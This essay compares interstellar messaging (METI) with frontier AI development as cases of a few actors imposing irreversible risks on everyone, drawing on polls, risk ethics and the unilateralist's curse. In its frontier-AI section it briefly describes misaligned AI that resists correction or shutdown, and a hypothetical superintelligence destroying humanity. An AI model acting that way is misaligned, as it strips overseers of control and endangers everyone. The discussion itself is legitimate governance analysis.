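# Interstellar messaging as an analogy for small groups imposing irreversible risks through AI

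## The two disputes and how they came to be compared

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) is the deliberate sending of signals to possible alien civilizations. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time, which a few companies build. The two technologies have almost nothing in common, but writers have compared them for more than a decade because critics of both complain that a small group is taking a risk that falls on everyone, that the harm may be permanent, and that nobody outside the group agreed to it. The comparison suggests that if METI senders should wait for wide agreement, then perhaps the companies that build frontier AI should too.

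### Messages to the stars

METI is an offshoot of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which listens for signals. The American astronomer Frank Drake ran the first modern search in 1960, when he pointed a radio telescope in West Virginia at two nearby stars. No search has found a message. In 2006 the Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev distinguished the two activities in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*: SETI searches for messages from aliens, and METI creates messages to them. Many writers use "active SETI" as another name for METI, but Zaitsev thought the two had different purposes, and for him METI meant telling other civilizations that they are not alone. He sent several messages from a radar at Evpatoria in Crimea, but he also wrote that the question of transmitting from Earth required competence beyond that of the specialist SETI group at the International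 Academy of Astronautics.

The best-known message left Earth on November 16, 1974, during a ceremony to reopen the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico after an upgrade. Astronomy's *Nov. 16, 1974* (2025) recounts that the guests heard nearly three minutes of two tones, which carried 1,679 bits of data. Drake and a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan had composed the message as a grid of 73 lines of 23 characters, which forms a crude picture that includes a human figure and the double helix of DNA. The target was M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away, and the transmission was so short that nobody there has a realistic chance of noticing it. The message served mainly to show what the telescope could do.

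Martin Ryle, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, objected all the same. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar research, the METI debate began when Ryle asked the International Astronomical Union to denounce sending messages to the stars. People still sent about a dozen intentional messages over the next forty years.

One of the more recent messages went to a much closer target. In October 2017 METI International, which the SETI researcher Douglas Vakoch had founded in San Francisco two years before, used a transmitter in Tromsø, Norway, to send a tutorial in mathematics and science to GJ 273b, a planet of Luyten's Star. The planet is a little over 12 light years away, so a reply could arrive within a generation.

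Vakoch explained the reasoning behind such messages to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an August 2024 podcast, *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*. SETI can currently detect only powerful signals aimed at Earth. Some civilizations may only listen, or may want a sign of interest before they answer. If every civilization waits for another to begin, no conversation starts, so METI is an attempt to begin one.

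Critics of interstellar messaging fear that it could draw the attention of a far more powerful civilization, whose intentions nobody can know, and that its response could harm or destroy humanity. They also object that anyone who owns a strong enough transmitter can impose this risk on everyone, including people not yet born.

Both sides expect any civilization that answers to be stronger than ours. Steven Johnson, a writer on science and technology, explained why with a calculation that Centauri Dreams repeats. The universe is almost 14 billion years old, so a civilization whose development ran ahead of ours by a tenth of one percent of that span would have had radio for 14 million years, compared with our one century. Vakoch reaches the same conclusion by arguing that if civilizations kept radio for only a hundred years or so, two of them would almost never overlap, so any that we reach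 will probably have lasted far longer than we have. The two sides disagree about how such a civilization would behave and who may decide to contact it.

### Frontier AI and the fear of losing control

As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable AI systems, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Critics of the companies fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a misaligned system could also resist correction or shutdown, people could lose control of it and, in the worst case, of their own future.

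Seth Baum's *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014) describes the fear of AI catastrophe as it stood before frontier AI in today's sense existed. In this scenario, an AI with general abilities designs a more intelligent AI, which designs a still more intelligent one, until the result is superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Such a system would do exactly what its programmers had told it to do, even if that was not what they wanted. In Baum's example, programmers want a system to excel at chess, and it converts the planet into a computer that can calculate better moves, killing everyone as a side effect.

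Companies no longer write goals into their most capable systems by hand. They train the systems on large amounts of data and reward some behaviour over others, so it is unclear what aims the systems end up with. The chess example still shows that a catastrophe would not require malice from the machine or its makers. The same holds for METI, whose practitioners hope to benefit humanity.

### How writers joined the two

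METI's critics were asking who should decide whether to send messages well before anyone drew a comparison with AI. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) called for international symposia and asked whether decisions should "just be left in the hands of individuals or small groups". The same question applies to any technology that lets a few people endanger everyone.

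Baum grouped METI with AI in 2014. He defined a "great downside dilemma" as a choice about whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it succeeded but could end civilization if it failed. He gave two precedents. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they thought the chance exceedingly small and went ahead. The second is METI, which Baum considered unresolved because humanity still does not know whether it is safe. The two future dilemmas he named were artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is intelligent across a wide range of domains, and injecting particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Baum thought these newer technologies were much more likely to cause catastrophe than METI, but he conceded that this was debatable because so little is known about contact with aliens.

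Elon Musk is the next link between the two disputes. In February 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a session on active SETI at its annual meeting in San Jose, California. Shortly beforehand, a group of scientists and others published a statement demanding worldwide discussion before anyone sent a message. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* called Musk the most intriguing signatory, since he had warned about artificial intelligence but had said less about extraterrestrial intelligence. That December, Musk co-founded OpenAI, which would develop AI without waiting for the kind of worldwide discussion he had asked of message senders.

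This may be inconsistency, or Musk may think the cases differ, because a person who expects others to build dangerous AI regardless has a reason to join them that a person worried about METI lacks. His signature does not show which explanation is right.

Johnson made the comparison explicitly in the *New York Times Magazine* in June 2017, in an article titled "Greetings, E.T. (Please Don't Murder Us.)". He had interviewed people on both sides of the METI dispute, including Vakoch, and concluded that society needed a new concept more than a new technology. In the passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he proposed "a special class of decisions that potentially create extinction-level risk". The class would cover technologies such as superintelligent computers and interventions such as METI. Anything in it that carried "even the slightest risk" of human extinction would need some novel form of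 global oversight. Johnson also took from the anthropologist Kathryn Denning the idea that humanity should decide how much risk it will tolerate. Without such arrangements, he wrote, the people willing to gamble set the agenda and everyone else lives with the results.

Baum and Johnson both group METI with AI, but they draw different conclusions. Baum thinks the two raise the same question but may deserve different answers, because the right choice depends on the size of each risk and on how bad life would be without the technology. Johnson wants one procedure for all decisions whose possible harm is severe enough. Under this rule, it doesn't matter that METI makes no one any money or that AI systems already do useful work. The rule keeps the comparison simple, but it could cover far too many activities, since it's easy to imagine a slight chance of extinction from a great many of them, and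 Johnson's passage offers no way to tell a serious chance from a fanciful one.

Nine of METI's critics replied to Johnson the next month in *METI: A Response to Steven Johnson* (2017), published on Centauri Dreams. They included the radio astronomer James Benford, the science fiction author David Brin and NASA's planetary protection officer Catharine Conley. They applauded the idea of a mechanism for decisions on long-term issues that could threaten humanity's future. They repeated Johnson's question, "who decides?", and warned that without an agreed approach the decision would fall to whoever had a powerful enough transmitter.

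Their support covers only half of Johnson's proposal, however, because the reply never mentions AI. It uses genetic engineering as its model. In the 1970s, conferences at Asilomar in California assessed the dangers of that technology while it was still largely theoretical. The compromises that followed made laboratories safer and let research continue under agreed rules, which shows that people can demand consultation without demanding a ban. Brin had cited the same precedent to reporters in 2015.

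Richard Bilder (2020), in *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)*, briefly brought the two subjects together in international law. In one sentence of this editorial comment, he lists AI with genetic engineering and nanotechnology among advances that may call for a collective international response. He then presents contact with extraterrestrials as another issue that deserves lawyers' attention, and the measures he discusses after that concern only SETI and METI.

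Few works therefore make the comparison directly, and there is no settled debate with known positions and standard replies. Johnson gives it a paragraph and Bilder a sentence. Baum gives METI about a page and AI rather more, but does not ask what a judgment about one would imply for the other. Most of the evidence relevant to the comparison comes from people who wrote about METI or AI without considering the other.

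### AI as an alien mind

A separate idea, easily confused with this analogy, is that an advanced AI would itself be something like an alien. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a March 2023 *Time* article calling for a shutdown of AI development, likened building superhuman AI to encountering an advanced alien civilization. Rebecca Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, traces the association back much further. The Soviet SETI scientist Iosif Shklovsky warned in 1965 that creating artificial intelligent beings might be fatal to a developing civilization. American and Soviet scientists discussed AI at their first joint SETI conference in 1971, and many SETI researchers now think that any intelligence they find will most likely be a machine.

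Charbonneau, a historian of science, argues that we know nothing about alien intelligence and so project onto it our anxieties about our own civilization. If she is right, the resemblance between fears of alien contact and fears of AI is weak evidence for either, because both come from the same worried people.

The comparison between the two decisions concerns what a small group may do to everyone else, so it does not depend on AI resembling an alien mind. It would apply equally to a technology with no mind, such as the stratospheric particles that Baum put in the same category. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (Miller and avturchin, 2025) connects the two subjects without comparing the decisions. It proposes that humanity use METI to warn any extraterrestrial listeners that Earth might soon produce an unfriendly superintelligence, but it leaves open whether the two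 decisions should follow the same rule.

### What the analogy has to show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share some further similarity. Such an argument can give its conclusion strong or weak support but never certainty, and the strength of the support depends on more than the number of similarities. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between horizontal relations, which hold between the two domains, and vertical relations, which hold between the properties within each domain. Paul Bartha, a later philosopher, objected that Hesse's theory relied too heavily on the horizontal relations. On his account, the success of an analogy depends on the link between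 the properties the two cases share and the property that the argument carries over from one to the other.

Critics of METI often point to Columbus, whose arrival was a disaster for the peoples of the Americas. In both cases a weaker society meets a stronger one, but Vakoch points out in his conversation with Mounk that the peoples of the Americas had not invited Columbus, who came anyway in search of resources. The story therefore supports the claim that such meetings go badly for the weaker side, but not the claim that keeping quiet prevents them. Vakoch adds that vivid comparisons like this sway people's estimates of risk even when the comparisons are poor.

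The inference from METI to AI needs the same scrutiny. In short form it runs "METI should wait for wide agreement, so frontier AI should too". With its steps filled in, it becomes:

1. People who send powerful messages to the stars expose everyone to a harm that may be permanent and whose probability no one knows, and they do so without a mandate, that is, without authority from the people at risk or from a body that represents them.
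2. For that reason, METI should wait for wide agreement.
3. Companies that build frontier AI also expose everyone to a harm of this description without a mandate.
4. So frontier AI should wait for wide agreement.

The argument depends on the words "for that reason". If the features in the first step are enough by themselves to create a duty to wait, the same duty applies to AI. But the case against METI may also depend on an assumption its critics seldom need to state, such as that the world loses very little if nobody transmits this century. If so, the third step would be true but the fourth would not follow from it, because the assumption may be false of AI.

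Some people will also reject the second step. The astronomer Seth Shostak, who spoke at the same 2015 press conference as Brin, was dismissive of international consultation and said he did not know "what the decision metric is", according to The Space Review. Even a sound analogy would show only that the two cases should be judged the same way, so it gives anyone who agrees with Shostak no reason to restrain AI. A reader who is sure that AI companies may proceed without the world's consent could instead infer that METI groups may do so too.

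Five differences could invalidate the inference. First, building a frontier AI system costs enormous sums, while a group can send a message with borrowed time on an existing transmitter. Second, AI companies compete for customers and investors, but METI has almost no market. Third, AI already does useful work, whereas we can only guess what aliens might teach us. Fourth, feedback can come within months for AI but takes decades at the least for METI. Fifth, researchers can examine an AI system before its release, but they cannot examine an undiscovered civilization.

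Two of these differences affect whether anyone could bring about a halt. The cost of frontier AI keeps the number of builders small, which ought to make a halt easier to enforce, but the money at stake makes each builder less willing to accept one. The benefits of AI, and the chance to learn about its dangers by testing it, affect whether a halt would be right.

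## Taking a risk on behalf of people who were not asked

The argument from METI to AI begins where the two cases are most alike, with the claim that a few people endanger everyone without a mandate. Critics made this claim about METI in a 2015 statement and about AI in a 2025 one. Both groups wanted agreement before anyone went further, though they did not ask for quite the same thing.

### Two calls for agreement first

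The METI statement of February 2015 was a response to a proposal by Vakoch and Shostak to begin powerful radio transmissions to neighbouring stars. The SETI Institute in California rejected the proposal, according to the SETI League, an association of radio astronomers, but critics feared that more attempts would follow. They argued in the statement that nobody can currently know how an extraterrestrial civilization would react to a message. The Space Review reported their conclusion that nobody should send one until there had been "a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion". Associations Now's *Phoning E.T.?* quotes another passage, which says that the decision must rest on "a worldwide consensus" and not on "the wishes of a few individuals with access to powerful communications equipment".

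The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. Lifting the ban would also require "strong public buy-in".

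The METI signatories asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone transmitted, which could end in an agreement to transmit. The AI signatories wanted superintelligence banned until scientists judged it safe and the public agreed to it, so a developer who proved that a system was safe would still need the public's agreement.

The AI demand is also narrower. The METI statement covers every deliberate message, while the prohibition covers only superintelligence and would let companies keep selling and improving less capable systems. Anyone who thinks all frontier AI should wait for wide agreement is therefore asking for more than the AI signatories did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was not even a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

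Dozens of people signed the METI statement, many of them scientists in astrobiology and related fields. Musk and Brin signed, but Stephen Hawking, the physicist who had warned most famously against contact, did not. The AI statement had more than 800 signatories at its launch (Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025), and the total later passed 71,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and an adviser to the Pope. The demand is hard to dismiss as the worry of one profession or party when its supporters are this varied. But the signatories chose themselves and make up fewer than one in 100,000 people alive,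 so they have no mandate either.

One objection to METI, that no single group should speak for the whole species, has no counterpart in AI. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, in Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* (2022), separates this objection from the question of whether METI is dangerous. In 1962 Soviet scientists beamed the words "MIR", "LENIN" and "USSR" at Venus in Morse code, and the signal is now travelling towards a star some 2,100 light years away. Someone with no fear of aliens could still object to being represented by that message.

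Later senders tried to meet that objection. For a 2008 transmission called A Message From Earth, users of the social network Bebo submitted and voted on its contents, but they had no vote on whether to send it. *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020) reports that half a million of the site's 12 million users took part. Building an AI system does not introduce humanity to anybody, so only the objection about danger applies to AI.

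### Whose tolerance for risk counts

Denning, the anthropologist whom Johnson interviewed, asked why astronomers, or any other profession, should set humanity's tolerance for risk. Astronomers can calculate how far a signal will carry, but they aren't trained to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is worth taking. Those who spend their careers hoping for contact also probably value it more than other people do, so they may judge the risk differently.

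At the 2015 press conference, Shostak argued that any attempt to reduce Earth's radio leakage would hamper every future generation that wanted to use powerful transmitters, and he added, "To me, that's a price I'm not willing to pay." He may be right about the burden on future generations, but whether to accept it is a value judgment, and an astronomer has no special authority to make it for anyone else.

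AI developers may be unusual in the same way. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that people who work in AI or machine learning were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. The subsample was probably small, and an even larger share of these workers supported heavy regulation, so the figure is only weak evidence that developers' tolerance for risk differs from the public's.

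*‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts an interview, broadcast by CBS in November 2025, in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation.

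His answer does not by itself show that Anthropic is doing wrong. Nobody elects the heads of drug companies or aircraft makers, but regulators who answer to elected governments decide whether their products may go on sale. The important question is whether somebody with a mandate can refuse permission. Some critics also doubt Amodei's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to an Anthropic warning about cyberattacks by accusing the company of frightening legislators into regulating its open-source competitors out of existence.

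Vakoch is in much the same position as Amodei. In 2015 Vakoch said that international discussion and transmission should both go ahead, and called it "either-or" thinking to suppose that people must choose between them. Amodei likewise asks for public rules while his company builds more capable systems. Both men can say they welcome oversight, but a discussion held while the activity continues comes too late to decide whether it should begin.

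### When people may endanger others without asking

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. The simplest rule would allow it only with the actual consent of each person at risk. Doctors follow such a rule when they operate on a patient or enrol one in a trial. The rule can't govern life in general, because anyone who drives to work slightly endangers every pedestrian and cyclist along the way and can't ask them. The same is true of flying an aeroplane over a town or lighting a gas stove in a block of flats. A rule against every unconsented risk would forbid all of these, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

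"Nobody asked us" is an incomplete objection to METI or to AI, because driving also puts people at risk without asking them. Critics need a principle that permits driving but forbids the activity they oppose.

Some philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Driving passes this test because almost everyone gains from roads, and a ban would burden most people more than the small danger does.

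The test is harder to apply to METI and AI because nobody has accident statistics for either. Careful people disagree enormously about the probability of catastrophe, and even if they knew it, they would disagree about how much risk to accept. It's also easy to imagine consent that people would never give, and asking them is a way to catch that mistake. A sender who is sure that aliens are kind can sincerely believe that everybody would approve of a message if they understood the matter, and an AI executive who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases can believe the same about building it.

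Other philosophers look at how an activity distributes danger and benefit. Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because drivers endanger one another but all of them get to travel. A factory that poisons a village to enrich owners who live elsewhere does not meet it, even if the total gain exceeds the total harm.

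METI is rather fair by comparison. Senders face the same danger as everyone else, they make little or no money, and knowledge from a reply could benefit people anywhere. AI developers also share the danger, but they and their investors stand to gain far more than a farmer who never uses their products. Even a person who uses a chatbot every day has hardly agreed to a risk of extinction. On this theory, the complaint against AI companies is stronger than the one against METI, unless AI's benefits spread widely enough to work to nearly everyone's advantage.

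### A danger that falls on everyone at once

These theories were made for ordinary risks, and a risk to the whole species strains them. Suppose that an activity gives each of the world's roughly 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. If the deaths are independent of each other, as road deaths mostly are, the expected number is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000,

and the actual number will almost certainly be close to that. Now suppose that a single event would kill either everyone or no one. The chance that nobody dies is 999,999 in a million, but the expected number of deaths is still 8,000, and each person's own chance of dying is exactly the same as before.

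A theory that considers only each individual's prospects in advance must treat the two activities alike. Under such a theory, someone who would accept this chance in return for a convenient road would have no complaint about accepting it for an interstellar message. Most people still think the all-or-nothing gamble is worse, and Johnson's special class of extinction-level decisions makes little sense unless they are right.

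Societies usually deal with risks after harm occurs as well as before. Courts award damages, insurers pay claims, and legislators tighten the rules. If a catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, nobody can make adequate amends. A company's promise to compensate its victims helps justify many ordinary risks, but it can't help justify a risk of this kind.

Another reason is that nobody can leave. A person who dislikes traffic can move to a quiet village, and a person who dislikes flying can take the train. Being able to leave is a weak substitute for consent, because those who stay show at least some willingness to put up with the danger. Nobody can move out of reach of a hostile civilization or an uncontrolled superintelligence, so the only protection left is a say in the decision. HeraldNet's *We need much more discussion before we phone E.T* argues similarly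 about METI that if all of humanity is exposed to the consequences, more people should share in deciding.

Extinction would also cut off every later generation, and this probably explains more of the difference than anything else. Future people cannot consent, so a rule requiring their actual consent would forbid dams and cities along with METI. It makes more sense to ask what a conscientious trustee would accept on their behalf, as a guardian does for a small child. A trustee would object strongly to risking their existence, but might also want them to have the medicine that AI could produce or the knowledge that contact could bring.

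Philosophers disagree about whether people who never come to exist can have a complaint against those who prevented their existence. The dispute matters less here because an existential catastrophe need not cause extinction. If humanity survived under the permanent control of aliens or machines, its descendants would exist and would have many reasons to complain.

The two cases differ in how much of the danger falls on people now alive. The Arecibo message will travel for so long that any harm from it would fall only on future people. Even the message to GJ 273b could not bring a response for about 25 years, and a physical visit would take longer. Most people who fear superintelligence expect it within the lifetimes of people living today. Pollsters can therefore ask many of the people whom AI endangers what they want, which is impossible for most of those whom METI might endanger.

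### What the public wants

Peter Hatfield, an astrophysicist, and Leah Trueblood, a legal scholar, commissioned a survey of 2,000 UK adults in September 2019. The polling firm Survation told respondents to imagine that scientists had received an unambiguous message from aliens on a distant planet, and asked how humanity's response should be determined. According to Astronomy's *How COVID-19 is preparing humanity for first contact*, 39% chose a team of scientists, 15% chose elected representatives, 11% chose a planet-wide referendum, and 11% chose a citizens' assembly of randomly selected adults. Another 23% did not know.

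Scientists drew more support than the three democratic options combined. This is awkward for Denning, because the public may be more willing than she is to let a profession decide. However, the survey made people pick one method, and when Hatfield and Trueblood talked to members of the public in person, many wanted a mixture of methods.

Respondents also said how they would vote in a worldwide referendum on whether to reply: 56% would vote to initiate contact and 13% would vote against. Hatfield and Trueblood cite a 2015 YouGov poll in Britain with a closer result: 46% favoured communication and 33% opposed it.

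We can infer little from these results about METI as its critics understand it, because answering a message differs from sending one unprompted. A person could favour replying and still object to strangers sending a first message on their behalf. A civilization that has already written to us has shown some interest in talking, and consultation before a reply is a fairly widely accepted norm. The International Academy of Astronautics adopted a protocol in 1989 under which nobody should reply until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place.

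The evidence on AI is richer, although nearly all of it comes from the United States. Bryson Gillette ran its survey online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Before answering questions about superhuman AI, respondents read a description of systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This last claim may have made some respondents more cautious.

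The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or at all, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 64% consists of 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who wanted confirmation of safety and control first.

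The 5% figure counts only people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. Together, the two answers drew 16% for superhuman AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option as an opponent of racing. His colleague Anthony Aguirre said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK and that the institute had, although it had surveyed only 2,000 Americans.

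Two newer polls offered different choices, and support for a halt depended heavily on the alternatives. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Most of its policy questions made voters choose between two options. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, gave a national sample of adults four options for the pace of AI development.

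| Pollster | Option closest to a halt | Share choosing it | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Never develop superhuman AI, or only once it can be controlled and made safe | 64% | Develop it through normal business or as quickly as possible (16%) |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | 63% | No regulation (17%) |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban | 21% | Mandatory safety standards (66%) |
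| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Slow development down (47%) |

The ban lost two thirds of its support once mandatory standards were an option. It would have stopped any system more powerful than today's, which goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, so the 21% figure doesn't measure support for the statement. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That is close to the statement's safety condition, but voters could only agree or disagree, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding demands when nobody mentions a downside.

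Other polls had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

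Across pollsters and question wordings, most Americans do not want these companies to decide by themselves how fast to develop AI. This is good evidence that the companies lack a popular mandate in the United States, but much weaker evidence that the public wants the prohibition, because many people who choose a halt over no rules seem content with strict rules.

### No metric and no consensus

Shostak's complaint that consultation lacks a "decision metric" has some merit. If no one can say what result would permit a transmission, the talks could go on indefinitely, and a demand for discussion would amount to a ban. The objection applies to the METI signatories, who didn't describe how the discussion should end.

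The AI signatories did better by stating conditions, but they did not specify how many scientists make a consensus "broad" or which public has to buy in. If 64% opposition shows that buy-in is absent, it is unclear whether 64% support would be enough, or whether Americans' support could stand in for everyone else's.

Still, the lack of a metric is a poor reason to leave the choice to whoever owns the equipment, because the owner has no metric either. Hatfield and Trueblood argue that experts should lead on questions with clear answers, while questions of judgment and trade-offs call for political representation. Legislatures regularly settle such questions. For example, they set speed limits without agreeing on the value of a life. On this view, the missing metric Shostak points to is a reason to make the decision politically.

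Reaching world consensus is a more serious difficulty. The Space Review doubted that humanity could reach consensus on any subject, or that a consensus on METI would represent such a divided species. If consensus means that nobody objects, a single government could block a message forever, and the same rule would give any country a veto over AI. Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* suggests a dialogue under the United Nations Security Council, where five states hold vetoes.

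Most of METI's critics don't need anything so demanding. Writing on Centauri Dreams (2013), Brin insisted that the critics had asked only for open and thorough discussions of the risk before small groups transmitted. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, told Nautilus that the purpose was "not to prevent communication" but to reach a rational decision. The 2015 statement went further by requiring a worldwide consensus, and its critics have focused on the word "consensus".

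Hatfield and Trueblood propose something between a conversation and a universal veto. Different parts of the world would nominate a team of scientists, who would draw on polls and citizens' assemblies and ideally work with elected politicians who specialise in science. They argue that consultation on a huge scale is possible, since more than 614 million people voted in India's 2019 general election. Their scheme would give a decision far more legitimacy than Vakoch or Amodei can claim alone, though it would not produce unanimity. It would also be slow, which matters more for AI than for interstellar messaging, where there is no urgency.

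### Whether governments have already given a mandate

AI companies can reply that they already have a mandate of sorts, because they work openly under the laws of elected governments that know about the danger and could stop them. Rogelberg reports that 38 American states had adopted AI transparency and safety measures by February 2026, so legislators are paying attention to the industry. President Trump, who was elected, has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Representative democracy doesn't require a vote on every issue, and a government may legitimately pursue a policy that most people oppose in polls.

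This is a good answer to anyone who says that nobody with authority has had a chance to object. But if legal toleration amounts to a mandate, METI senders have one too. Governments have left them alone for decades, and NASA itself transmitted a Beatles song into deep space in 2008. The objection therefore gives no reason to treat the cases differently, because if it succeeds, it removes the complaint against both.

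It also covers too few people. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and their government can't consent for the rest. Even within the United States, voters have a weak link to AI policy. The AP-NORC poll found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought that either major party had an advantage on the issue, so it is hard to change course by voting. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Balara (2025) reports that in an earlier Fox News poll, eight in ten favoured careful development, but voters were divided over who should regulate it.

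A government's tolerance of a danger is closer to a mandate when representatives have considered the danger and decided to accept it. AI is an issue in American elections, and 74% of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected it to become more important. The longer elected officials debate AI and leave it legal, the more their inaction resembles a decision to accept the risk, at least on behalf of their own citizens. Hatfield and Trueblood note that national politicians have shown little interest in SETI, so their tolerance of METI looks more like neglect than permission.

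## What it costs to act and how many can do it

A government that refused permission for METI or frontier AI would have to stop everyone able to go ahead without it, which is easier with five possible actors than with five thousand. The number of actors also affects how likely a harmful act is, even if all of them mean well.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each wants to act only if the result would be good for the world. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each person estimates it, and some estimates are too high while others are too low. Anyone whose estimate is positive acts, whatever the others think, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for the whole group. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone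 who overestimates its value enough to take it.

Suppose that the true value is −1, and that each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person then goes ahead only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of

p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that at least one of n people goes ahead is

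P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 5 people, the probability that at least one acts is 0.58, and with 20 it is 0.97. Nobody in the model is selfish or inclined towards action. The average estimate of a large group would be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the goods' value.

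Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The probabilities above are not forecasts for METI or AI, since nobody knows the true value of either. People in one field read the same papers and share many of the same hopes, so their errors are not independent. If all 20 people always made the same error, the probability would stay at 0.16. Real groups fall between that case and full independence, so adding members raises the danger by less than the formula implies.

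### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy called the principle of conformity, under which people in this position should "reduce [their] likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" until the group as a whole no longer acts too often or too rarely. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest safeguard is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If that is impractical, each person can require a higher estimate of the act's value before going ahead, because someone about to act alone is probably the most optimistic member of the group. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should proceed on any estimate above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 if two people can act and to 1 if four can. A third option is for the group to decide, for example by majority vote, and for members to comply even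 if they still disagree. In the example above, a majority of five people would approve the harmful act only 3% of the time, whereas at least one of them would carry it out 58% of the time if each were free to act. The majority would still approve an act with a true value of +1 about 97% of the time.

A vote among those with the means to act leaves out people who could have acquired the means but didn't because they thought the activity was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem without settling it. It is serious for both METI and AI, because the people who take up either activity are probably more optimistic about it than everyone else. A vote among the heads of AI companies would correct for one unusually optimistic executive, but not for the optimism of the whole group.

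The model also applies when any one member can block a good act. If a message had a true value of +1 and 20 governments could each veto it, the probability that at least one would wrongly block it is again 0.97. Requiring every government's consent is therefore as prone to error as letting any government act alone, which favours majority decisions over the strict consensus that some of METI's critics have demanded.

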